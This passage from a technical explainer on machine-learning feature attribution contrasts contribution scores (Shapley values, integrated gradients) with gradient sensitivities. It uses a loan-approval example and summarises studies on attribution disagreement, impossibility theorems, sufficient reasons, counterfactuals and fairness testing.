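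Standardising the features, which means subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation, removes this conflict. Apart from a constant, the function becomes f = a* + 3b*, with derivatives of 1 and 3. Their squares, 1 and 9, match the contributions to the variance. But the ranking for one person can still differ from the ranking by derivatives. For someone with a* = 2 and b* = 0.1, a* contributes 2 relative to the average and b* contributes 0.3, even though b* has the larger derivative.

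Standardising doesn't help when a function levels off. The function f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 its derivative is 0, so a small decrease in x wouldn't change the output. But setting x to a baseline of 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0, so relative to that baseline, x contributes the whole output. Similarly, the savings and guarantor of the loan applicant at (1,1,1) each have a derivative of 0 in the loan formula, because either one is enough, but their Shapley values are 1/6 each.

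The reverse happens when a feature is at its baseline value. If f = 1000x and the baseline is 0, the slope is 1,000 everywhere, but at x = 0 the feature contributes nothing. Suppose a loan applicant has an income but no savings or guarantor, and the baseline applicant has none of the three. The lender refuses them both, so there is no difference in output to explain, and all three of her Shapley values are 0. To find out how to get the loan, she needs her derivatives, which are 0 for income, 1 for savings and 1 for a guarantor.

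### Turning slopes into contributions

Gradient times input is the simplest way to convert a sensitivity into a contribution. It multiplies each feature's value by its derivative:

x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

In a linear model, this product is exactly what the feature adds to the output. For other models it relies on the approximation f(x) − f(0) ≈ Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i, which assumes the slope at x holds all the way back to zero. The method therefore has a hidden baseline in which every feature is 0. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) points out that the meaning of this baseline depends on how the data were prepared. If the features have been standardised, 0 is the average.

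Gradient times input fails on the function that levels off, since at x = 2 it gives 2 × 0 = 0. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, fixes this by averaging the slope along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

From 0 to 2, the slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct contribution of 1.

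The scores satisfy completeness if f is smooth enough. By the chain rule, the output changes with α at the rate Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i. Integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change, f(x) − f(x′), and the integral of each term in the sum is one feature's score.

We can apply both methods to the loan formula and to the earlier small network, which computes z = 2i + s + g − 2.5 and converts it to a probability. The loan applicant is at (1,1,1), and the baseline is (0,0,0).

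| Model | Method | Income | Savings | Guarantor | Sum | Actual change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Formula | Integrated gradients | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| Network | Gradient times input | 0.298 | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.597 | 0.742 |
| Network | Integrated gradients | 0.371 | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.742 | 0.742 |

For the loan formula, integrated gradients equal the Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on arrival when each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, so that at time α each of the other features has arrived with probability α. Because the formula is linear in each feature separately, this average equals the average slope along the line. The two methods can differ for other functions. For f = x₁²·x₂ at (1,1) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂,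 while the Shapley values are 1/2 each.

Both conversions multiply a slope by a distance from the baseline, and a sensitivity does not include that distance. A feature at its baseline therefore always scores 0, and changing the baseline can change a contribution even though the model at x stays the same.

### A network that forecasts a known system

Higgs and colleagues tested the distinction on a network for which they could calculate the right answers independently. They used the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified description of convection in a fluid:

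dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

The system's path circles two lobes shaped like a butterfly's wings. A small disturbance makes little difference within a lobe but can change which way the path goes next when it occurs between them.

They trained a neural network with three hidden layers to forecast all three variables 0.25 time units ahead, and it reproduced 99.99% of the variation in the test data. They then calculated how the real system's future state depends on its present state, using only the equations. From these physical derivatives they built three references:

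- the derivatives themselves, to compare with the network's gradients;
- the derivatives multiplied by the state, to compare with gradient times input and with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the units at each layer;
- the derivatives averaged along a path from a baseline and multiplied by the distance from it, to compare with integrated gradients and Shapley values.

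They compared seven explanation methods with each other and with the references at 500 states, for all nine input-output pairs. The methods fell into three groups, and each group contained the reference built for it. Correlations between the gradient group and the gradient-times-input group ranged from −0.08 to 0.02. When they ignored the signs of the scores, the correlations were still at most 0.35. With one LRP rule excluded, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and at 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one.

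Importance and sensitivity disagree between the lobes, where x and y are close to 0. Small changes in x and y matter most there, so the gradients are largest, but gradient times input assigns x and y very little importance because it multiplies the gradients by values near 0.

Some of this result follows from the design. Each reference uses the same formula as the methods it is meant to match, so a network with accurate derivatives was bound to produce the three groups. The correlations are near zero partly because x and y are negative about as often as they are positive, so multiplying the gradients by them scrambles the gradients' signs. The experiment does show that the disagreement is large in a trained network and doesn't come from errors in the explanation methods, because the physical references differ from each other in the same way.

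Less predictably, the network's scores matched the physical references worst in the lobes, where its forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly in the lobes, so a network can forecast well there even with the wrong derivatives. Between the lobes, its forecasts were less accurate, but its derivatives were closer to the real ones. The network's forecasting record would therefore mislead someone trying to learn about the physical system from its scores, whichever kind they used. The study is an August 2026 preprint about a system with only three variables, and Higgs and colleagues describe it as a best case.

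In larger systems, sensitivities are easier to check than contributions. Weather forecasters have long used adjoint models, programs that calculate the derivatives of a physical forecasting model, and they can compare a network's gradients with those derivatives. According to Higgs and colleagues, a 2026 comparison by Tian and colleagues found that GraphCast, a neural weather model, overestimated sensitivities to moisture by an order of magnitude. Contributions have no comparable standard, so Higgs and colleagues had to invent two of their three references.

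### Simulated data with known contributions

Niklas Koenen and Marvin Wright, in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, took a different approach. They generated data from additive formulas,

Y = β₀ + β₁·g(X₁) + … + β_p·g(X_p) + noise,

so each feature's true contribution to a case is known to be β_j·g(x_j). They trained neural networks on the data and measured how well each method's scores for a feature tracked its true contributions across 1,000 test cases. They repeated each setting 200 times with 12 features.

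Gradients and SmoothGrad failed this test. Their correlations with the true contributions varied widely around zero for continuous features and were sometimes strongly negative for binary ones. Correlations were consistently high for methods based on Shapley values and for integrated gradients with the average as the baseline. Gradient times input did well on linear effects and much worse on nonlinear ones.

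We should expect this failure from the definitions. In a linear model, a feature's gradient is the coefficient β_j for everyone, so it can't track a contribution that varies from person to person. If the effect is quadratic, the contribution is x² and the gradient is 2x, and these are uncorrelated when x is distributed symmetrically around 0.

The gradients did much better when the task changed. Koenen and Wright generated 20 features, only ten of which affected the outcome, and tested whether each method ranked those ten highest in each case. Gradients separated the two kinds of features almost perfectly when the effects were linear, and they did very well on nonlinear effects even with little training data. Integrated gradients with a single baseline did noticeably worse. A feature that matters can contribute almost nothing in a case where its value is near the baseline, but in a linear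 model its gradient is never zero. Methods based on Shapley values were also reliable at this task, and the best of them did better than gradients on nonlinear effects when there was plenty of data.

A sensitivity can be a poor measure of how much a feature contributed to one prediction but still a good indicator of whether the model uses the feature at all. Guidotti and colleagues scored explanation methods by how closely they matched the true function's gradients. Koenen and Wright also object that this is the wrong standard for a method designed to measure contributions. Their simulations leave out correlated features and interactions, so they show how the methods behave under favourable conditions.

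### Gradients and images

The same problem appeared early in image recognition. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) examined Inception, a large image classifier, and found that the pixels with the highest gradients often lay outside the object the network had identified. In a picture of a camera, most of them were outside the camera. Either those pixels were important to the network's computation or gradients were a poor measure of importance. The paper favours the second explanation because the highest gradients were still mostly outside the camera in an ablated version of the image, and further images showed the same pattern.

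Judging a saliency map by whether it highlights the object assumes that the network uses the object. In 2021, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tried to avoid this assumption with a test called DiffROAR:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all the other pixels to zero.
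3. Train a new network of the same type on each copy.
4. Subtract the accuracy of the network trained on the bottom pixels from the accuracy of the one trained on the top pixels.

A random ranking gives an average difference of 0, and a negative difference means the pixels ranked lowest were more useful. Shah and colleagues ran this test with fractions from 5% to 100% on four image datasets. Standard networks gave mixed results. On photographs of house numbers, a simple network's gradients ranked the pixels in a useful order at every fraction below 100%, but elsewhere the order could be badly wrong. The gradients of adversarially trained networks, which learn to resist small deliberate changes to their inputs, were consistently better.

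DiffROAR measures how useful the pixels are to a newly trained network, which may rely on different pixels from the original one. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the information was. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the other a square with two diagonals that carries no information. The gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

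If the digit is at the bottom of an image, the gradients also highlight the top, because other images have their digits there. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, and they proved that it happens for a very wide network with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the dataset.

The paper presents the result as a failure of gradients, which it is if gradients are supposed to show what determined the class of this image. But the network has learned to detect digits in both places, so its output may well respond to changes in the empty block. If so, the gradients measure sensitivity correctly, and the mistake is to read them as importance.

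A separate objection applies to the gradients of classifiers. An image classifier usually computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax formula, which divides e^{S_c} for class c by the sum of e^{S_k} over all classes. Srinivas and Fleuret (2021), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g(x) to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, since the factor e^{g(x)} cancels. But it changes the gradient of every score by the gradient of g, which can be anything. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions and have completely different saliency maps. Both kinds of explanation have this problem, since contributions to the raw score change as well. Explaining the probability, or the difference between two classes' scores, avoids it.

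### Why contributions don't predict what a change would do

People often use contribution scores to predict how a model would respond if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for many models this can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's score is what it would be if its function were the whole model.

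Two lenders each calculate a credit score from income alone. Both give 60 points to an applicant who earns $50,000 and 40 points to the baseline, a person with no income. Between $45,000 and $55,000, lender A's score rises by one point for every extra $1,000, while lender B's falls by one point. Below $45,000, each lender's score follows a straight line from 40 points at zero income to its value at $45,000. Completeness requires income's attribution to be 60 − 40 = 20 points for both lenders.

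Suppose the applicant sees only the attribution of 20 and has to say whether a slightly higher income would raise her score. If she answers yes with probability p, she is right about lender A with probability p and about lender B with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, the same total she would get by tossing a coin without looking at the attribution.

The general proof uses the same construction. Choose any behaviour for the model near x, and any score for feature j. Build a model that depends only on feature j, give it the chosen behaviour near x, and bend it elsewhere until f(x) minus its average over the baseline equals the chosen score. Linearity means that the feature's score can be worked out as if it were the only one, and completeness then fixes it. Any local behaviour is therefore compatible with any score. Whatever rule someone uses to choose between two kinds of local behaviour,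 the worst-case rates satisfy

true negative rate ≤ 1 − true positive rate,

and a coin toss already achieves equality.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around x, and the baseline must include some values outside the neighbourhood of interest, since otherwise bending the model elsewhere would not affect the score. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the argument extends to features that can take only a limited set of values, if that set has more than a few values. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain the bent functions, which is true of moderately sized neural networks but not of linear models. In a linear model with known baseline values, a feature's contribution determines its slope as long as the feature differs from its baseline.

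The theorem doesn't cover features with only two values, but they can lead to similar mistakes. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise an analysis of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. A Shapley value averages a criterion's effect over different combinations of the other criteria. If there are two criteria, and adding the first raises the result by 1 when the second doesn't apply but lowers it by 1 when the second does, the first has an average effect of 0. Dropping it when both apply would still change the result by 1.

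### Does this happen in practice?

The theorem is a worst-case result, showing that misleading models exist within a class but not that training produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the average case, using models f(x) = a·xⁿ − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They prove that if the average of Xⁿ over the baseline is between 1/2 and 1, the score and the slope at x = 1 differ in sign between 25% and 50% of the time.

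For example, let n = 2, let a = 1, and let the baseline be −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The output at x = 1 is 0 and its average over the baseline is 0.64, so x scores −0.64. But the slope at x = 1 is 1, so a higher x would raise the output. With this baseline, the score and the slope differ in sign for about 31% of the possible values of a. The result evidently also requires the baseline to average zero, a condition missing from the printed statement. If the baseline is always 0.8, the signs differ for only about 2% of those values.

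They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. For 20 examples per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output responded. They then tested attribution scores as predictors of whether increasing the feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and of whether the output was unusually responsive to the feature.

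SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing, including the ones that measure sensitivity. The image results are weaker evidence about the difference between the two kinds of score than the tabular results, because the image tests treated single pixels as features, and changing one pixel by 10% probably has very little effect on most classifiers.

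The experiments partly answer the objection that the theorem depends on artificial models. They don't show that the contributions were wrong, because they included no comparison with true contributions. Koenen and Wright made such a comparison, and the same kinds of methods performed well.

### Gradients and direct queries

The theorem doesn't apply to gradients because they depend only on the model's behaviour right next to x, so changing the function farther away doesn't affect them. At $50,000, the gradient is +1 point per $1,000 for lender A and −1 point per $1,000 for lender B, which is enough to distinguish the two. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for small enough changes, gradients can reliably distinguish a feature that affects the output from one that barely does.

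The guarantee holds only until the slope changes. The applicant can't learn anything about an income of $60,000 from Lender A's gradient at $50,000. For the function that levels off, the gradient of 0 at x = 2 is accurate for any decrease in x of up to 1, but a decrease of 1.5 would halve the output.

Another option is to try the change and see what happens. Suppose we want to know whether the output changes by at least ε at any point as the feature rises from its present value by up to δ, and we know that the function's slope is never steeper than L. If the output does change by ε somewhere, it must also differ from its present value over a stretch of about 2ε/L around that point. If the whole stretch lies within the range, which has a width of δ, a random query there has a chance of about 2ε/(Lδ) of landing in it. Bilodeau and colleagues give the probability that at least one of n queries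 finds the change as

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

If the feature has no effect, no query will find one, so false alarms are impossible. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of finding the change, so five queries find it 92% of the time.

When features can change together, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that with ten features, it takes roughly 20,000 queries to exceed 90%. Testing the same ten features one at a time would take only about 50 queries, but would miss effects that appear only when several change at once. The loan applicant has only three features with two values each, so seven queries cover every possible change to her application, and a contribution score can't add anything to what she learns from them about how to get the loan.

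### The case for one problem

Scholbeck and colleagues argue that importance and sensitivity are a single problem. In their view, every method of explaining a trained model takes the model, some settings and some data, and returns information about how the features influence the predictions. Sensitivity analysis studies this influence, so they count permutation importance, Shapley values, LIME and counterfactuals as forms of sensitivity analysis. They want to abandon the classification in a 2018 survey by Guidotti and colleagues, which lists sensitivity analysis as one approach among several.

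Scholbeck and colleagues think that treating machine learning and sensitivity analysis as separate fields has led to duplicated work and missing credit, and much of their evidence is historical. Wassily Hoeffding published the decomposition of a function into main effects and interactions in 1948, and Sobol indices are based on it. Machine-learning researchers later redeveloped parts of it under the names "partial dependence" and "functional analysis of variance". Ablation analysis, a method for tuning machine-learning systems that changes one setting after another, closely resembles the one-factor-at-a-time designs of older sensitivity analysis. Analysts of simulations had also been grouping inputs for decades before machine-learning researchers began to measure the importance of groups of features.

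Sensitivity analysts also handle different meanings of importance by choosing a "setting", such as factor prioritisation or factor fixing, before they choose a method. The setting determines what importance means, so importance is one of the things a sensitivity analysis can measure rather than an alternative to it.

Importance and sensitivity are mathematically close. A contribution f(x) − f(x′) is the response to a large change, from the baseline to the input, and a derivative is the rate of response to a very small one. Enlarging the step of a finite difference moves from the derivative toward the contribution, through the changes in between. Derivatives and shares of variance conflict over f = 10a + b, but both are standard tools of sensitivity analysis, so that conflict lies within one field.

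### When permutation importance is a Sobol index

For whole models, an importance score and a sensitivity score can be the same quantity. The link between permutation importance and the total Sobol index, which came up earlier, has a short proof. Suppose that the model predicts perfectly, the features are independent, and the error is the squared difference between the prediction and the truth. Then:

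1. The original error is 0, and the error after shuffling is the squared change in the output. The importance of feature j is therefore PI_j = E[(f(X₋ⱼ, X′ⱼ) − f(X₋ⱼ, X_j))²].
2. Hold the other features, X₋ⱼ, at some fixed values. Because the features are independent, X_j and X′ⱼ are two independent draws from the same distribution, and so are the two outputs. Call them U and U′.
3. U and U′ have the same average, so E[(U − U′)²] = Var(U) + Var(U′) = 2·Var(U).
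4. Averaging over the other features gives PI_j = 2·E[Var(f(X) | X₋ⱼ)].

The average on the right is the total Sobol index before it is divided by the output's variance. In the loan model, the terms that involve income have a total variance of 12/64, and income's permutation importance is twice this, or 3/8.

The proof doesn't require perfect prediction. If the outcomes contain random noise but the model always predicts their true average, the noise adds the same amount to the error before and after shuffling, so it cancels. Systematic mistakes break the identity. For example, if repayment depends on income alone but the model also uses savings, savings has a permutation importance of 0 but a positive total Sobol index. Correlation also breaks it. When income and savings always occur together, savings has a total Sobol index of 0 but a permutation importance of 1/8.

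### An organising choice

Dividing feature attribution into importance and sensitivity is one way to organise the subject. The mathematics doesn't require it, and Scholbeck's single framework is equally consistent. The division is most useful for single predictions, where a feature's contribution and its slope can differ in size, rank and sign. People who use it have to state whether they want to explain an outcome or find out what a change would do. A refused applicant, for example, can see why a list of contributions shouldn't be treated as advice. Researchers can also use the division to test each method against a suitable standard, as Koenen and Wright recommend.

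One drawback of the division is that it separates methods that share most of their mathematics, which makes it easier to overlook results such as the identity above. Some methods also don't fit clearly into either category. LIME's coefficients can describe a slope or a comparison with other people, depending on whether its software sorts the features into bins. Permutation importance measures reliance on a feature, but does so by changing the feature's value.

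Two categories may also be too few, because importance scores depend on the baseline used. Higgs and colleagues describe a network that predicts the average global temperature from a map of temperatures. When Mamalakis and colleagues explained its predictions in 2023 with a baseline of zero, the scores were spread over the tropics and subtropics and reflected the physics of sunlight and the greenhouse effect. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the baseline, the scores showed which regions had made 2022 warmer than the pre-industrial period, mainly land and mid-latitude oceans. With a projected map for 2025 as the baseline, the scores showed what made 2022 cooler by 0.3°C, and they were small everywhere. All three maps measure importance, but readers can't tell what is being compared unless they know the baseline.

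## Which other explanation problems can be built from these two?

People often want an explanation other than a score for each feature. They may want a short list of features that settles a decision, the smallest change that would reverse it, or evidence that a lender ignores an applicant's race. We can build these problems from what importance and sensitivity methods compute before they score the features. Importance methods compute v(S), the output of the model f when only the features in a set S are present. Sensitivity methods compute how f responds when features change. Several of the new problems can be derived exactly from one of these computations, but few can be derived from the scores.

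### Choosing a small subset

Suppose we want the k features that preserve as much of one output as possible:

maximise v(S) subject to |S| = k.

One shortcut is to take the k features with the highest importance scores. This is exact for an additive model with a fixed baseline, because v(S) − v(∅) is then the sum of the scores of the features in S.

The shortcut of keeping the features with the highest Shapley values fails when features duplicate each other. Suppose a credit score gives 3 points to anyone who has savings or a guarantor, and 1 point to anyone with a steady job. An applicant with all three gets 4 points, and a baseline applicant with none gets 0. The Shapley values are 1.5 for savings, 1.5 for the guarantor and 1 for the job. Keeping the top two, savings and the guarantor, preserves 3 points, but keeping savings and the job preserves all 4.

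### Sufficient reasons

A set S is sufficient for the output f(x) if every input that agrees with x on S gets the same output:

for all z: z_S = x_S ⟹ f(z) = f(x).

A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we drop any feature. For the loan applicant at (1,1,1), income and savings guarantee approval, and so do income and a guarantor. Income alone doesn't, and neither do savings and a guarantor together. Her sufficient reasons are therefore {income, savings} and {income, guarantor}.

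If the output is 0 or 1 and every input has some chance of occurring in the background population, we can find these sets from v, because an approval rate of 1 means that the model approves everyone who shares the features in the set. With the eight equally likely applicants, v is 3/4 for income, 1/2 for savings and a guarantor together, and 1 for each sufficient reason. This doesn't work when the output can take other values. If the model outputs 1 for our applicant, and 0 and 2 for the only other people who share the features in S, the average is also 1, even though the features in S don't determine the output.

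We can't recover the sufficient reasons for a decision from the Shapley values alone. Each feature had a Shapley value of 1/3 at all three lenders, whether the lender required all three features, any two, or any one. But an applicant with all three features has one sufficient reason at the first lender (all three features together), three at the second (each pair), and three at the third (each single feature).

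A program can find one sufficient reason by starting with all the features and testing each in turn. It removes a feature if a logic solver proves that the remaining ones are still sufficient. If it tests savings first, it ends with {income, guarantor}, and if it tests the guarantor first, it ends with {income, savings}.

The proof has to cover every possible input, including combinations that never occur. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023) point out in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* that this makes sufficient reasons unnecessarily long. In the population where income and savings always occur together, either one settles the decision for every real applicant. If we consider only those applicants, the sufficient reasons become {income} and {savings}, without the guarantor. Sufficient reasons therefore depend on which inputs we consider, much as importance scores depend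 on the baseline.

*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) relaxes the definition so that the output only has to stay the same with probability at least δ. Anchors, the rule-search method described earlier, estimates this probability by sampling.

### Interaction scores

Savings and a guarantor can replace each other in the loan model, which their separate scores of 1/6 don't reveal. The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999, measures this for features j and k:

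I_jk = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] · [v(S ∪ {j,k}) − v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S ∪ {k}) + v(S)],

where S runs over all sets that contain neither feature. The second bracket is what the two features add together, minus what they add separately.

For savings and the guarantor, S can be empty or contain income. With the all-zero baseline, all four outputs are 0 when income is absent, so the bracket is 0. When income is present, the bracket is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Each case has weight 1/2, so the index is −1/2. A negative index means the two features are substitutes. Income has an index of +1/2 with each of them, because income helps only when at least one of them is present. If the baseline is the whole population, the indices shrink to −3/16 and +1/16, but their signs stay the same.

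The index can be computed exactly from importance values, since it is the difference between two Shapley values for the same feature. If the guarantor is always absent, income and savings share the credit for approval, and savings has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the guarantor is always present, income is enough for approval, and savings has a value of 0. Subtracting the first value from the second gives an index of −1/2.

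Interaction indices also separate the three lenders. For each pair of features, the index is +1/2 at the lender that requires all three, 0 at the lender that requires any two, and −1/2 at the lender that requires any one. A zero index doesn't establish that two features act independently. The lender that requires any two needs both features in a pair when the third is absent but only one of them when it is present, so effects of +1 and −1 cancel. The number of pairs also grows quickly, reaching 4,950 for 100 features.

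### Averaging local scores into a global ranking

A common way to rank features for a whole model is to average the magnitudes of their local scores:

G_j = E[|φ_j(X)|].

We have to average magnitudes because signed scores can cancel. In the loan model with the population as background, each feature's signed Shapley values average 0 over the eight applicants. Their magnitudes average 3/8 for income and 1/8 each for savings and the guarantor. These averages match the permutation scores based on changes in the model's decisions.

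The match doesn't hold in general, and two global measures can even rank features differently. Suppose a credit score subtracts 10 points from the 1% of applicants with a fraud warning on file. It also adds half a point for the half of applicants with a steady job and subtracts half a point for the rest. The average magnitude of the Shapley values is about 0.2 for the fraud warning and 0.5 for the job, so the job ranks first. But the fraud warning contributes 0.99 to the variance of the score and the job contributes 0.25, so Sobol indices rank the warning first. The Shapley ranking is more useful to a lender concerned with typical applicants, and the Sobol ranking is more useful to one concerned with rare, large effects.

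### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is the solution to

minimise d(x, z) subject to f(z) ≠ f(x),

where d is some measure of distance. Sensitivity analysis fixes a change and measures the response. A counterfactual search fixes the response and looks for the smallest change that produces it.

In a linear model that approves when w·x + b is above 0, the derivatives solve the problem exactly. The nearest point on the boundary lies in the direction of w, at a distance of |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. The small network from earlier approves when 2i + s + g − 2.5 is above 0. At (1,1,1) this total is 1.5, so the distance to the boundary is 1.5/√6, or about 0.61. The nearest boundary point is (0.5, 0.75, 0.75), which matches no real applicant because their inputs are all 0 or 1.

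For such features, counting how many change makes more sense. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features whose change can alter the output. The applicant at (1,1,1) has two such sets, {income} and {savings, guarantor}. The first is smaller, but the second is also minimal, because she would still get the loan if she lost only her savings or only her guarantor. The derivatives of the loan formula at this point are 1, 0 and 0, so they identify only the first set.

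A refused applicant can use the same sets as advice. For someone with only an income, the contrastive sets are {savings} and {guarantor}, so gaining either would get her the loan.

For models with continuous features, a method by Sandra Wachter and colleagues finds a counterfactual z by minimising the sum of two terms. The first measures how far the output at z is from the desired output, and the second grows with the distance between z and x. DiCE, a later method, finds several counterfactuals at once and favours sets whose members differ from each other.

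### Adversarial robustness

A model is robust at x, up to a distance ε, if no change of that size alters its output:

for all z: d(x, z) ≤ ε ⟹ f(z) = f(x).

A decision is robust to changes of size up to ε exactly when the nearest counterfactual is more than ε away, so a method that solves one problem also solves the other. If we count changed features, the approval of the applicant at (1,1,1) isn't robust to a single change, because she would be denied the loan if she lost her income. The rejection of an applicant with none of the three features is robust to a single change, because no one feature is enough for approval.

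A derivative at x can't prove robustness, because the function may become steeper farther away. The small network gives our applicant an approval probability of about 0.82, and the three slopes at that point add up to about 0.60. If the slopes stayed constant, the probability would fall to 0.5 when all three features were lowered by 0.53 each. In fact, it falls to 0.5 when they are lowered by only 0.375 each.

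A bound on the slope everywhere, called a Lipschitz constant, does give a proof. The network's three slopes never add up to more than 1, so a reduction of less than 0.32 can't take the probability from 0.82 to 0.5. The bound is conservative, because the reduction actually needed is larger than 0.32.

Counterfactuals and adversarial examples use the same mathematics for different purposes. An attacker looks for a change that should not affect the correct answer, such as faint noise in a photograph. A loan applicant needs a change that she can make and that the lender will accept as real, so her search has to exclude changes such as becoming younger.

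### Dependence on a protected attribute

A model makes no direct use of a protected attribute j, such as race, if changing that attribute alone never changes the output:

f(z₋ⱼ, a) = f(z₋ⱼ, a′) for all z₋ⱼ, a and a′.

In other words, the output has no sensitivity to the attribute anywhere. If the features are independent and every combination can occur, this is the same as the attribute having a total Sobol index of 0.

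If the law forbids lenders to consider guarantors, one applicant's result isn't enough to show that a lender complies. Removing the guarantor of the applicant at (1,1,1) doesn't change her decision, but the same change reverses the decision for applicants with an income, a guarantor and no savings, who make up an eighth of all applicants.

Low importance scores cannot replace this test. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) examined a neural network that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. It has 222 features: 200 possible complaints, 13 triage measures of severity, and 9 demographic features, including race and gender. LIME gave more weight to the complaints, so an auditor who used only LIME might have considered the model fair. SHAP and a score based on DiCE ranked the demographic features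 higher. Mothilal and colleagues note that some of these features may be legitimate medical signals. Changing a patient's recorded race and rerunning the model would be a better test of whether the model depends directly on race than any of the three rankings.

Passing the test also doesn't prove fairness. A lender that never reads an applicant's race has zero sensitivity to it, but can still treat applicants unequally by using their neighbourhood as a proxy.

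### Where the two lines of derivation meet

Sufficient reasons came from importance, and contrastive sets from sensitivity. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that each family determines the other. Their proof builds on Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faults in systems and uses hitting sets. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each, and is minimal if we can't drop any member.

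The argument has two directions:

1. Hold the features in S fixed and let all the others vary. The output can change exactly when the varying features include a whole contrastive set. So S is sufficient exactly when it contains at least one feature from every contrastive set.
2. Let the features in Y vary and hold all the others fixed. The output can't change exactly when the fixed features include a whole sufficient reason. So changing Y can alter the output exactly when Y contains at least one feature from every sufficient reason.

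The minimal sets on each side are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the other side. For our applicant, a set that hits both {income} and {savings, guarantor} must contain income and at least one of the other two, so the minimal ones are {income, savings} and {income, guarantor}. A set that hits both of those must contain either income or both savings and guarantor, so the minimal ones are {income} and {savings, guarantor} again.

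A feature therefore belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some contrastive set, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states. Researchers call such a feature relevant. An irrelevant feature never helps to guarantee the output, and changing the output never requires changing that feature.

### Turning reasons back into scores

An applicant with many sufficient reasons may not know which to consider. Yu and colleagues therefore define formal feature attribution as the share of sufficient reasons that contain a feature:

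FFA(i) = (number of sufficient reasons that contain i) / (number of sufficient reasons).

For our applicant, income appears in both reasons and scores 1, while savings and the guarantor each appear in one and score 1/2. These scores add up to 2, the average length of a reason, whereas Shapley values add up to the change in output.

A feature in a reason of length two arguably matters more than one in a reason of length ten. A weighted version therefore gives each reason equal weight and divides that weight equally among its features, which gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

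Yu and colleagues illustrate the measure with a small ensemble of decision trees that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For a separated salesman with a bachelor's degree who works 40 hours a week or less, it predicts a lower income. The sufficient reasons are {education, hours} and {education, marital status}, which have the same structure as the reasons for the loan. Education therefore scores 1, while hours and marital status each score 1/2. LIME and SHAP assigned some importance to his family relationship, which appears in neither reason, and neither method ranked education first.

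### How far attributions and counterfactuals disagree

Mothilal and colleagues treat attribution and counterfactuals as measures of necessity and sufficiency. A feature's value is necessary to the extent that changing it alters the output, and sufficient to the extent that keeping it preserves the output while other features vary. One of their examples, with weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5, makes the same eight decisions as the loan model. Every approved applicant with an income would be rejected without it, so the necessity of income is 1. Savings and a guarantor each have a necessity of 1/2. The sufficiency of each feature is the approval rate among applicants who have it, which is 3/4 for income and 1/2 for each of the others.

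Their example of a disagreement has two features that range from 0 to 1, and a model that approves when

0.45·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ ≥ 0.5.

The applicant has a value of 1 for both. The counterfactual scores below are the shares of generated counterfactuals in which a feature changed.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, median applicant as baseline | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| SHAP, training data as baseline | 0.69 | 0.28 |
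| DiCE | 0.975 | 0.967 |
| Wachter's method | 1.0 | 0.975 |

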